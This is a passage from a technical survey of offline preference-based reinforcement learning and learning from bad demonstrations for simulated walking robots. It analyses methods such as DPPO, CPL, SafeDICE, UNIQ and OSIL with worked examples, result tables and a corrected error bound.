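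The push makes the most difference when good behaviour is rare. Consider a state where 20% of the recorded torques are +1, 80% are −1, and every segment with +1 beats every segment with −1. If comparisons within each group split evenly, the +1 segments win 90% of the time and the −1 segments 40%. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its net pull gives:

| λ | Total pull towards +1 | Total pull towards −1 | Policy's output |
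|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 | +1 |

The output goes all the way to one side because DPPO uses the unsquared distance, whose gradient is equally strong at any distance. A clone trained with squared error would output a value in between. By the same calculation, +1 has to make up more than about 29% of the recordings for the output to go to +1 at λ = 0, but only about 14% at λ = 0.5.

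This method counts whole segments, so it has the same weakness as all segment labels. When a segment that ends in a stumble loses a comparison, training also pushes the policy away from the good strides in that segment.

### Evidence from the walker and the hopper

In the opening example, a clone copied unpreferred behaviour and a DPPO policy avoided it. An and colleagues trained both on the walker's medium-replay data and compared them on two segments. The objective should produce this result, but this is a single example that the researchers selected, and they do not report how often either policy showed unpreferred behaviour over many segments or attempts.

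The example also doesn't show whether the push was responsible, since a policy that only copied preferred segments might have avoided the same behaviour. Training DPPO with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged would test this, but the experiments did not include it. An and colleagues tested λ values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on hopper's medium-replay data, and concluded that the regulariser is crucial but its exact strength matters much less. Since λ = 1 makes the push as strong as the pull, this is evidence that too much push does harm, but not that some push is better than none.

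### Contrastive Preference Learning

An and colleagues chose their distance for simplicity. Hejna and colleagues arrive at a similar objective from an assumption about people, the regret account, in which a person prefers the segment whose actions fall less short of the best available. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), uses a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. In that setting, the best policy π\* and the advantage A\*, which is the negative of regret, determine each other:

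A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

The constant α sets how much variety is worth. With α = 1, an action that the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one that it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −4.6. CPL substitutes this expression into the regret version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = logistic(α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁺ | s_t⁺) − α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁻ | s_t⁻))

Each segment's total is now a discounted sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in that segment. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of people's labels, which is ordinary supervised learning with no reward or value function. In the experiments the discount factor γ was 1, so every step counted equally. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start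 from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. The undetermined constant also disappears, because adding the same amount to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to one. But CPL depends on the regret account being right, so its interpretation of the labels would be wrong for someone who judges only what happens within the segment. On the walker's medium-replay data, CPL did worse than Preference Transformer. Hejna and colleagues suggest that these labels may not follow the regret account, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

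CPL resembles DPPO even more closely in practice. In the robot-arm tests, Hejna and colleagues used a bell curve of fixed width as the policy and computed log π(a | s) as minus the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action. CPL therefore compares sums of squared distances, while DPPO compares averages of unsquared distances. For the D4RL tests, they took DPPO's code, kept its preference predictor, made the policy probabilistic and replaced the loss.

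The robot-arm tests provide some of the evidence that the DPPO experiments lack on whether it helps to push a policy away from unpreferred behavior. Hejna and colleagues trained policies for six tasks until they succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts at each task, and cut them into 64-step segments. They compared CPL with several methods. One cloned all the segments and then only the preferred ones, so it never pushed the policy away from the unpreferred ones. Another learned a reward and trained a policy on it with IQL. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than these methods on five of the six tasks. However, the labels came from a program that calculated regret, so they fitted CPL's assumption better than people's labels might. CPL's loss also differs from cloning in other ways, so the push may not explain all of the improvement.

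Giving each segment more comparisons improved CPL on every task except the one in which the arm slides a plate. Based on the net-pull calculation, this may be because a segment compared only once has a win share of either all or nothing, so a decent attempt that happened to be compared with an excellent one counts as purely bad. With more comparisons, a segment's share of wins becomes a better measure of its quality.

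### Pushing towards actions nobody recorded

A policy can satisfy a comparison by making the unpreferred action less likely, but the comparison does not determine which action should replace it. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the action that was never compared.

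The same thing can happen when people agree. If they always prefer the first action to the second, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. The policies below both make the preferred action nine times as likely as the unpreferred one, so with α = 1 and no regularisation, they have the same loss.

| Preferred action | Unpreferred action | Unrecorded action | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
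|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

To separate such policies, CPL multiplies the unpreferred segment's total by λ, a factor borrowed from DPPO. At λ = 0.5, the policy that stays with recorded actions has a much lower loss. Hejna and colleagues prove that when two comparisons have the same original loss, the regularised loss is lower for the one whose actions are more likely under the policy. The regulariser breaks ties in this way, so it discourages unrecorded actions but doesn't forbid them.

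In robot control, where actions are continuous, the two methods differ in how much they limit the push away from unpreferred actions. Suppose that in one state people prefer a torque of 0.2 to a torque of 0. For any λ between 0 and 1, DPPO's score is highest when the policy outputs exactly 0.2, because above 0.2 the pull towards 0.2 is stronger than the push away from 0. At λ = 1 the two cancel, so all torques of 0.2 or more score equally well and the policy can drift above 0.2.

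With squared distances, as in CPL's robot-arm policies, the push grows as the policy moves away. For a preferred action a⁺ and an unpreferred action a⁻ in the same state, the loss is lowest at

a⁺ + (a⁺ − a⁻) λ / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5 the best output is 0.4, twice the torque that people preferred. At λ = 0.75 it is 0.8, and as λ approaches 1 it grows without limit. Going further in the preferred direction may be right, as it was for T-REX when better demonstrations covered more distance, but nobody has expressed a preference for a torque of 0.4. The formula applies to one consistent comparison. A dataset in which a⁻ sometimes wins would keep the policy closer to the recordings.

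Both methods also gradually limit the effect of pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, because the logistic function flattens out. CPL sums over the dozens of steps in a segment, so the margin can grow large enough to eliminate almost all of that effect. DPPO averages over the steps, so its margins stay small and the effect barely decreases.

Neither limit helps much in a state where every recorded action is bad. In the earlier case of a walker pitching forward, the recorded torques of −1 and −0.5 both lead to a fall, while +0.5 would keep it upright. If segments with either torque nearly always lose, and those with −1 lose more often, DPPO moves the output up past −0.5. The output then keeps going past +0.5 to the largest torque allowed, because no preferred action holds it back, and nothing in the training ensures that this torque keeps the walker upright. Setting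 λ = 0.5 makes the pull stronger than the push over the whole dataset, but the push can still be stronger in one group of states.

Hejna and colleagues tried two other restraints. One adds a cloning term, which pulls the policy towards all recorded actions, preferred or not. The other clones the data to get a reference policy, then replaces each log π with the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's. The λ regulariser performed best in their experiments. Cloning the data before training on the comparisons helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

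### A reward implied by the value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network but keep reinforcement learning. Value-based algorithms normally start from a reward and calculate Q. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) works backwards and reads the reward off Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If an action is worth 10 and the next state is worth 9.6, with γ = 0.99, the implied reward for the step is 10 − 0.99 × 9.6, or about 0.5. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts Q until they fit people's labels. It alternates these updates with updates to V, using the rule from an existing algorithm, usually IQL. For a given policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a separate reward network would be redundant.

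The constant that comparisons leave undetermined causes trouble here too. If the implied rewards all rise by the same amount, the predicted preferences stay the same while Q keeps growing, and training may never converge. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of each implied reward. When they removed it, the score on hopper's medium-replay data fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and the walker's fell from 59.9 to 4.9. The penalty keeps the rewards near zero, but zero is a convention unrelated to how bad people think a fall is. IPL could therefore still make an early fall look better or worse than it should.

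IPL also doesn't push the policy away from unpreferred behavior. Its last step is weighted cloning, as in IQL, with weights that are always positive. This keeps the policy close to the recordings, which avoids the danger described in the previous section but also gives up the benefit of pushing away. IPL's practical advantages are its smaller size, about 279,000 parameters compared with 2.9 million for Preference Transformer, and results that varied less between training runs. Hejna and Sadigh note that the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. This sometimes made training unstable, and performance often peaked before the end.

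### Choosing among recorded behaviours

Another way to restrain the push is to apply it to a description of the behaviour instead of to the actions. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this with offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO). An encoder network summarises a trajectory as a vector z, and a policy network receives z along with the state and learns to reproduce that trajectory. This is still cloning, but the policy no longer has to mix different behaviours, because z indicates which one to copy.

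OPPO then searches for the vector z\* of an ideal trajectory. For each labelled pair, with vectors z⁺ and z⁻, it minimises

max(‖z\* − z⁺‖ − ‖z\* − z⁻‖ + m, 0)

The loss pulls z\* towards the preferred trajectory and pushes it away from the unpreferred one. The loss is zero once z\* is closer to the preferred trajectory by the margin m. The labels also train the encoder to place trajectories that people judge differently further apart. After training, the robot runs the policy with z\* as its input.

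Kang and colleagues tested how much the choice of vector matters by running the same trained policy with z\*, with the vector of the highest-return recording, and with the vector of the lowest-return recording. The table gives the normalised scores on the medium-replay data.

| Robot | z\* | Best recording | Worst recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 88.9 | 78.6 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 71.7 | 55.7 | 6.8 |
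| Half-cheetah | 39.8 | 35.6 | 33.9 |

The walker's policy can stumble or walk depending on its input, so OPPO has learned both behaviours and avoids stumbling by not selecting it. If z\* is in the wrong place, the policy can still produce the unpreferred behaviour. The vector could also drift away from anything in the recordings, which would make the policy's output unreliable. The margin, a limit on the length of the vectors and the training on whole trajectories all help prevent this.

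These results used 50,000 labels computed from the true return, far more than a person would provide. With 1,000 labels, the score on hopper's medium-replay data fell from 88.9 to 60.4, and with 500 it was 68.5 but varied widely between runs. Kang and colleagues call the method robust to the number of labels, which fits their results on hopper's medium-expert data but not on its medium-replay data.

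### Learning what actions lead to before seeing any labels

OPPO can only select behaviour that resembles a recording. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also search for a vector z, but their policy uses predictions of where actions lead. Before it sees any labels, their method learns from the recordings how often the robot will visit each later state after taking a given action, with later visits discounted. It stores this as the product of two learned vectors, a "forward" one, F, for the current state and action and a "backward" one, B, for the later state. The estimated value of an action for task z is then

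Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

and the policy takes the action with the highest value. If the rewards were known, z would be the average of B multiplied by the reward. With comparisons, the method averages B over each segment to get b⁺ and b⁻ and looks for the z that minimises

−log logistic(z · b⁺ − z · b⁻)

Yang and colleagues show that, under two standard conditions, their objective is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features in B. So although they describe the method as learning without a reward model, it does fit a reward. That reward has only a few hundred adjustable numbers, which makes it much harder to overfit than a large network. In the experiments B depended only on the state, so the implied reward could penalise a stumbling posture but not the torques themselves.

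The tests used a different simulator, the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings from a robot that had explored without a task. A program labelled 2,000 pairs using the true returns. The table gives the average return on the four walker tasks, for the search alone and after a further stage that adjusts F, B and z together.

| Task | DPPO | OPPO | Search only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
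| Walk | 218.0 | 219.6 | 714.3 | 961.5 |
| Stand | 403.1 | 413.4 | 677.7 | 980.3 |
| Run | 91.8 | 93.6 | 282.8 | 503.7 |
| Flip | 256.4 | 263.2 | 458.7 | 606.0 |

DPPO and OPPO probably did badly because they learn by imitating recorded segments, and the recordings contained little good walking. The preferred segment in a pair was often just the less bad one. DPPO can also move the policy away from the worst segments, but it has few good ones to move it towards. The forward-backward method estimates the long-term results of each action, so it can put together behaviour that no single recording shows.

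The method fixes the length of the vectors, so z can change only in direction and cannot grow without limit to separate a pair. After the search alone, z can still end up far from the vectors of any recorded segment, and Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings it closer to them. The policy still picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if that action was never recorded, so it depends on accurate estimates. In tasks where a point had to reach a corner of a square, the fine-tuned policy earned an average return of 926.6 for the top left corner and 6.2 for the bottom right, which the point had rarely visited during exploration.

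## Learning from demonstrations labelled only as bad

Comparing segments takes effort, and sometimes nobody has done it. The only labels may be records of what went wrong, such as footage from cars that crashed or chatbot replies that users reported. The learner then has a few trajectories marked as bad and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes good behaviour with more of the bad. It has to work out from the unlabelled set what to do instead. In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) set out this problem and proposed a method that later papers use as a baseline.

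### Why distance from the bad data is an unstable goal

Most methods for this problem use the state-action distribution d(s, a), which is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted. An imitation learner can minimise the KL divergence between its own distribution and an expert's. The obvious way to use bad data is to do the reverse and maximise

KL(d_π ‖ d_bad) = Σ d_π(s, a) log [d_π(s, a) / d_bad(s, a)]

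This divergence has a minimum of zero but no upper bound. Suppose there are two actions and the bad demonstrator always takes the second, so d_bad is (0, 1). A policy that takes the first action once in a thousand visits has an infinite divergence, because the sum includes 0.001 × log(0.001/0), and so does a policy that always takes the first action. A policy that takes the bad action 99.9% of the time therefore scores as well under the objective as one that never takes it.

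In practice the learner has to estimate d_bad, and gets small numbers instead of zeros. If the estimate for the first action is one in a million, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of 13.8. If the estimate is one in a trillion, the divergence is 27.6. Training would then be driven by errors in the estimates. Jang and colleagues also considered adding a term that keeps the policy close to the unlabelled data, but the divergence from the bad data can still grow without limit.

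### Subtracting the bad behaviour from the mixture

SafeDICE turns the problem back into imitation. It assumes that the unlabelled data combine one good policy and one bad policy, with a share α of bad behaviour:

d_mix = (1 − α) d_good + α d_bad

Rearranging this gives a distribution to imitate:

d_good = (d_mix − α d_bad) / (1 − α)

The policy minimises its divergence from this distribution, so the objective has a lowest value and training can settle there.

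The share α is unknown. If the estimate is too low, some bad behaviour remains after the subtraction. If it is too high, some frequencies become negative. Jang and colleagues choose the largest value that keeps them all at zero or above:

α̂ = min d_mix(s, a) / d_bad(s, a)

This works well if the bad policy often takes some action that the good policy almost never takes. Nearly all recordings of that action come from the bad policy, so the ratio is close to α. The table shows an example with two actions and α = 0.5.

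| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bad policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixture | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mixture divided by bad | 2.75 | 0.5625 |
| Recovered distribution | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.5625, slightly above the true share, because the good policy sometimes takes the second action too. The subtraction removes that action entirely, including the good policy's 10%. With exact frequencies, α̂ is never lower than α, so the method tends to remove too much.

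To estimate the ratio, SafeDICE trains a discriminator to distinguish labelled bad pairs from unlabelled ones. If the discriminator outputs c for a pair, the estimated ratio is 1/c − 1, and α̂ is the smallest estimate in the unlabelled data. Because α̂ is a minimum, one overconfident output could make it too low and leave bad behaviour in the target.

The method then gives each pair a reward, r = log(d_good / d_mix), using the recovered distribution for d_good. The reward is positive for actions that are more common in good behaviour than in the mixture. Training also has to respect the fact that a policy can visit a state only by starting there or arriving from another state. This requirement introduces a function ν(s), which works much like a value function, and the final weight for a recorded action is

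w(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) + γ ν(s′) − ν(s) − 1)

where s′ is the next state. An action can therefore lose weight because of where it leads, even if the action itself looks harmless. When Jang and colleagues removed the requirement in a test on a simulated walker, the results became worse.

SafeDICE subtracts bad behaviour in an earlier step, but its last step clones the unlabelled data with positive weights, so no term pushes the policy away from bad actions. If every recorded action in a state is bad, the method can only make the policy less likely to reach that state.

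### A correction to the error bound

Jang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in the recovered distribution, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Their limit is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the smallest ratio of d_good to d_bad. In the example above, ε is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so the limit is 0.111, compared with an actual error of 0.1.

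The bound fails for other distributions. Let the good policy be (0.5, 0.5) and the bad policy (0, 1), so that ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1/3. With α = 0.5, the mixture is (0.25, 0.75) and α̂ is 0.75. The recovered distribution is (1, 0), which has an error of 0.5.

The cause is a wrong sign in the proof. Since α̂ = α + (1 − α)ε, the denominator 1 − α̂ equals (1 − α)(1 − ε), but the proof has (1 − α)(1 + ε). With the correct sign,

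error = D × ε / (1 − ε)

where D is the total variation distance between the good and bad distributions. D cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the corrected bound is simply ε. The paper's main conclusion survives, because the error still approaches zero if the good policy almost never does something that the bad policy does. Neither version of the bound covers the error from estimating d_bad with only a few trajectories.

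### Results on Walker, Quadruped and Cartpole

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on the Walker, Quadruped and Cartpole tasks from the Real-World RL suite. This Walker is a different task from D4RL's walker2d. For each task, they trained one policy to maximise the reward and another to maximise the reward minus a penalty for breaking a safety limit. The limit applied to joint speeds in Walker and Quadruped, and to the cart's position in Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole.

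On Walker, the good and bad demonstrations both had an average return of 940, but the average safety cost was 56 for the good ones and 378 for the bad ones. Ranking by return could not have separated them, so this task tests unpreferred behaviour that is not suboptimal. The learner had 2,000 unlabelled demonstrations and 10 labelled as bad, compared with 50 labelled demonstrations on Quadruped and 80 on Cartpole.

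The table gives average costs, where lower is better. The preference-based baseline learns a reward from comparisons and uses it for weighted cloning. Here, DWBC, the discriminator-based form of weighted cloning, learned from bad examples instead of expert ones.

| Task | Good demonstrations | Plain clone | Preference-based | DWBC | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 56 | 152 | 128 | 106 | 69 |
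| Quadruped | 97 | 178 | 170 | 167 | 148 |
| Cartpole | 72 | 184 | 230 | 190 | 155 |

SafeDICE had the lowest cost on all three tasks, and its normalised return stayed above 99. Jang and colleagues gave DWBC an advantage by reporting its best result from eight settings of a constant, while SafeDICE needed no such search. However, SafeDICE came close to the good demonstrations only on Walker, where it closed 87% of the gap between the plain clone and those demonstrations. It closed 37% on Quadruped and 26% on Cartpole, where 34% of its attempts still broke the limit.

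In the worst tenth of Cartpole attempts, SafeDICE had an average cost of 404, slightly above plain cloning's 393. Jang and colleagues explain that some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. This can only be part of the reason, because an offline method trained with the true rewards and costs averaged 184.

### Bad behaviour hidden in the unlabelled data

The preference-based baseline did better than plain cloning on Walker and Quadruped, but on Cartpole it had a higher cost than plain cloning and its normalised return fell to 84. The baseline had no human comparisons, so Jang and colleagues generated some by treating every unlabelled trajectory as better than every labelled bad one. They point out that this also favours the bad behaviour in the unlabelled data. If half the unlabelled trajectories are bad, half of these comparisons rank one bad trajectory above another.

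Such a comparison does no harm if the two demonstrations show exactly the same behaviour, because the reward model always predicts equal totals for them and the pair cannot change its scores. If the model can tell the demonstrations apart, it can fit the comparisons by giving low scores to the particular demonstrations labelled as bad and high scores to everything else, including the hidden bad behaviour. This is easier when there are few labelled demonstrations. On Walker, the baseline performed about as well as SafeDICE with 50 labelled demonstrations but was sensitive to having fewer. In a small grid of rooms, where behaviour repeats exactly, the baseline avoided the bad route completely.

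Jang and colleagues did not test whether contamination caused the failure on Cartpole. The baseline may also have failed because it uses the learned reward as the cloning weight, and comparisons determine that reward only up to an added constant. For example, scores of 1 for a good action and 0.2 for a bad one give the good action five times the weight, but adding 2 to both scores reduces the ratio to about 1.4. If the constant makes some scores negative, training pushes the policy away from those actions without limit.

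A test with more contamination supports the general argument. In *UNIQ*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) used 1,600 unsafe trajectories and 400 safe ones as unlabelled data for four navigation tasks. They created comparisons in the same way and used them to train Inverse Preference Learning. This method had a higher average cost than plain cloning on all four tasks, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to the many comparisons between two unsafe trajectories.

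Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *SafeMIL*, reduce the problem by comparing groups of trajectories, which they call bags. One bag holds K labelled bad trajectories and the other holds K unlabelled ones. If a share g of the unlabelled data is good, the probability that the unlabelled bag contains at least one good trajectory is

1 − (1 − g)^K

With g = 0.2, the chance of drawing at least one good trajectory from the unlabelled data is 20% for single trajectories and 97% for bags of 16. SafeMIL uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a cost model that gives the labelled bag a higher average cost than the unlabelled one. If all bad trajectories are about equally costly, one good trajectory in the unlabelled bag is enough to make this comparison correct. SafeMIL then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted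 cost.

The tests used 50 labelled bad trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones. In three of the six tasks, a walker, a swimmer and a four-legged robot had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. These tasks resemble the case of a user who dislikes a very fast gait. SafeMIL was safer than all the baselines, including SafeDICE, on these three tasks. On the swimming task, increasing K from 1 to 128 improved safety until the gains levelled off. The results were less clear on the three navigation tasks. SafeMIL was safer on one and competitive on another, but on the third, an adaptation of T-REX that ranked individual trajectories was safer.

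Burnwal and colleagues report a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. They measure cost as the excess over that of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so the total cost was not necessarily 3.7 times lower.

### Moving away from bad data without expert examples

Hoang and colleagues object that what SafeDICE imitates may not be desirable, since it depends on the quality of the unlabelled data. Suppose the data are one third good, one third mediocre and one third bad. Subtracting the bad third leaves a target that is half mediocre. Their own method, UNIQ, returns to the idea of maximising the distance from the bad data, but with a different measure of distance. It minimises the following over both a reward r and a policy π:

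E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

The first two terms favour a reward that is low on the bad data and high for the policy's own behaviour. H(π) encourages varied actions, and ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward, meant to stop the objective from improving indefinitely as the reward becomes more extreme. *No Experts, No Problem* (NeurIPS 2025) presents the method.

Because there are few labelled trajectories, UNIQ estimates the average over bad data by reweighting the unlabelled data. The weight for each pair is

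τ(s, a) = d_bad(s, a) / d_mix(s, a)

UNIQ then learns a value function and uses it for weighted behavioural cloning. It therefore also gives recorded actions positive weights, although its objective is to move the policy away from bad behaviour.

The table gives return and cost for the navigation tasks with 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. The robot, either a simple point or a car, has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

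| Task | Plain clone, return / cost | SafeDICE, return / cost | UNIQ, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car, goals | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point, buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ has by far the lowest costs, but on the button tasks it also loses about two thirds or more of the clone's return. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unsafe actions leaves no high-return options. Returns in the safe data were also lower on these tasks, so some loss is expected. But a robot that barely moves also touches few hazards, so the low cost alone does not show that UNIQ learned to press buttons safely.

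The weight τ may be another reason for the lost return. In a mixture that is 80% bad, an action that only the bad policy takes has a τ of 1/0.8, or 1.25. An action that both policies take equally often has a τ of 1, so UNIQ treats it as almost as bad. Both policies presumably drive towards buttons equally often.

In two of the environments, UNIQ also had a lower cost than a clone trained only on safe demonstrations. Perfectly filtering out the bad data would only match that clone, so this is evidence that UNIQ did more than filter.

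The quality of the unlabelled data affected UNIQ's results in tests, although Hoang and colleagues argue that in theory it does not. On the car's goal task, UNIQ's cost rose from 15.4 with the easiest mixture to 53.1 with the hardest, where the plain clone's cost was 56.2. Theory and tests may differ because weighted cloning still needs good actions to copy.

### Adding one expert demonstration

A single good example makes it much clearer what should replace the bad behaviour. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* introduces ContraDICE, which minimises

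KL(d_π ‖ d_good) − α KL(d_π ‖ d_bad)

Here α is a chosen constant that sets the strength of the push, and d_good comes from expert demonstrations. Subtracting a divergence can create local minima where training might get stuck. The objective avoids this if α is at most 1, because the only term that is nonlinear in d_π when the two divergences are written out is (1 − α) Σ d_π log d_π, which is convex when α is below 1 and zero when α equals 1.

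If the policy could choose its action frequencies freely, the best distribution for α below 1 would be proportional to

(d_good / d_bad^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Setting α to 0.5 gives a policy of about (0.997, 0.003) for the earlier example, where the good policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the bad policy is (0.2, 0.8). Pushing away from the bad policy strengthens the expert's preference for the first action, but an action that the expert never takes still has zero probability.

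The formula can still give too much weight to rare actions. Suppose the expert takes three actions with frequencies of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the bad demonstrator takes them with frequencies of 0.50, 0.4999 and 0.0001. With α = 0.5, the third action's share rises from 1% to about 50%, only because the bad demonstrator almost never takes it. The limit on α makes the optimisation easier but does not remove this sensitivity to small frequencies.

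ContraDICE's tests used one expert trajectory and ten bad ones. The unlabelled data combined a full random or medium D4RL dataset with 30 expert trajectories. The table compares ContraDICE with a version that ignores the bad trajectories.

| Robot | Random mixture, without / with bad data | Medium mixture, without / with bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.4 / 86.7 | 48.6 / 77.6 |
| Hopper | 79.4 / 93.6 | 70.6 / 103.7 |
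| Walker2d | 97.5 / 107.4 | 99.8 / 108.2 |

Across 18 datasets, including robot-hand and kitchen tasks, the method averaged 94.1 with the bad data and 78.8 without it. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that labelled bad data can help. But α differed between tasks, which gives the full method an advantage over a version with α fixed at zero. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, but it is not designed to use an expert trajectory.

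"Bad" here also means suboptimal rather than disliked, because the bad trajectories came from random or partly trained policies. The tests therefore do not show whether the method can avoid a fast gait that people dislike. A paper with an almost identical abstract appeared at ICML 2026 under the name *DualCOIL*.

### Learning a cost for each action

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, criticise SafeDICE for assuming that unlabelled behaviour is either good or bad, when real recordings contain many degrees of safety. OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action by comparing labelled bad trajectories with unlabelled ones. It then trains a network, Q_c, to predict the total discounted cost that follows an action. The policy minimises

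−E[log π(a | s)] + κ E[Q_c(s, π(s))]

The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is a push term, because it moves the policy towards actions with a lower predicted cost, even ones nobody recorded. The true value of Q_c cannot exceed 100 with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, so this push lacks the infinite rewards of the KL version. The strength κ also falls when the policy's actions look safer than the recorded ones. The remaining risk is that the network mistakenly predicts a low cost for an unrecorded action.

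OSIL was about 2.8 times better on safety than the best baseline across the six tasks that Burnwal and colleagues used for SafeMIL. The baselines did not include SafeMIL, so comparing OSIL's 2.8 with SafeMIL's 3.7 does not show which method is better. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, and the preference-based baseline outperformed it.

This reverses the order in SafeDICE's own tests, probably because the data differ. Jang and colleagues built their unlabelled data from two policies, as SafeDICE assumes, while the OSIL tests used all trajectories with a high enough return, whatever their cost. Contaminated comparisons may do less damage in the OSIL tests because, as Burnwal and colleagues argue, unlabelled trajectories are still safer on average than the labelled bad ones.

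OSIL also tolerated some labelling errors. On one navigation task, it still performed best when 20% of the trajectories marked as bad were ordinary unlabelled ones, although its performance fell as the errors increased.

When the bad set included low-reward trajectories as well as unsafe ones, none of the methods learned a safer policy on either of the two tasks tested. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot can earn a low reward in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and a few examples cannot cover them all. The same difficulty would arise for a walker whose users dislike stumbling, shuffling and running too fast.

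### Good steps in bad trajectories

A label on a whole trajectory, like a label on a segment, applies to the good steps as well as the bad ones. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that UNIQ does not separate the two.

SafeDICE handles one version of this problem well. Suppose a stride makes up 1% of both the good and the bad behaviour. It then makes up 1% of the mixture too, and it stays at 1% after SafeDICE subtracts any share of the bad data and rescales the rest. But SafeDICE would remove a skilful recovery that appears only in trajectories marked as bad, because the subtraction treats it the same way as the mistakes around it.

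Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, addresses the problem by estimating the quality of individual decisions. HALIDE, an earlier method in the dissertation, weights whole trajectories by their quality. Its successor, CCHAL, divides each trajectory's rank among its decisions according to how much each seems to have contributed to the outcome. CCHAL also gives more weight to decisions where experts and non-experts behave differently, and it learns from comparisons with failed trajectories. It outperformed HALIDE on three medical-record datasets and one tutoring-system dataset. Neither domain involves keeping a body balanced, so the result may not carry over to walking robots.

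Another solution is to label safe behaviour instead of bad behaviour. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, and another set that perform well but may be unsafe. The policy imitates the high-performing set as closely as it can while taking only actions that also occur in the safe set. It does not have to match how often the safe demonstrators took each action, so it can be faster than they were. The policy therefore avoids dangerous actions that might have gone unmarked if only bad behaviour were labelled, but it also avoids any good action that the safe demonstrators never took.

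## How the methods are tested on locomotion and how they score

Researchers usually test preference methods on the D4RL recordings of the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah. They hide the recorded rewards, collect preference labels for 100 to 500 pairs of segments, and train a policy offline on the labels and the rest of the recordings. Then they run the policy in the simulator and report its normalised score under the task's true reward.

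In their tests of DPPO, An and colleagues trained each method five times on each dataset, using different random seeds, and ran each trained policy for ten attempts. Each score is therefore an average over 50 attempts but only five training runs, which can differ greatly.

### Who labels the segments

Several papers reuse the human labels that Changyeon Kim and colleagues released with Preference Transformer. For the hopper and the walker, the set has 500 labelled pairs of 100-step segments per medium-replay dataset and 100 per medium-expert dataset. An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 pairs for the walker's medium-replay data because they found this was enough for reasonable performance.

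The labellers followed written rules describing the desired behaviour, which for the hopper included keeping its balance and not falling. Kim and colleagues' set has no half-cheetah labels, so An and colleagues, who designed DPPO, labelled 500 medium-replay pairs and 100 medium-expert pairs themselves. For each pair, they took segments from two randomly chosen recordings and applied the distance-first rule described earlier. Their labelling gave DPPO no obvious advantage, since every method learned from the same labels, but people who know the task's reward may judge running differently from people who don't.

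### Scripted labels and simulated mistakes

Many papers replace the human labeler with a program, called a scripted teacher, that adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the one with the higher total. Its labels are free and perfectly consistent. When An and colleagues switched from human to scripted labels, DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL scored about the same, but Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of labels as interchangeable.

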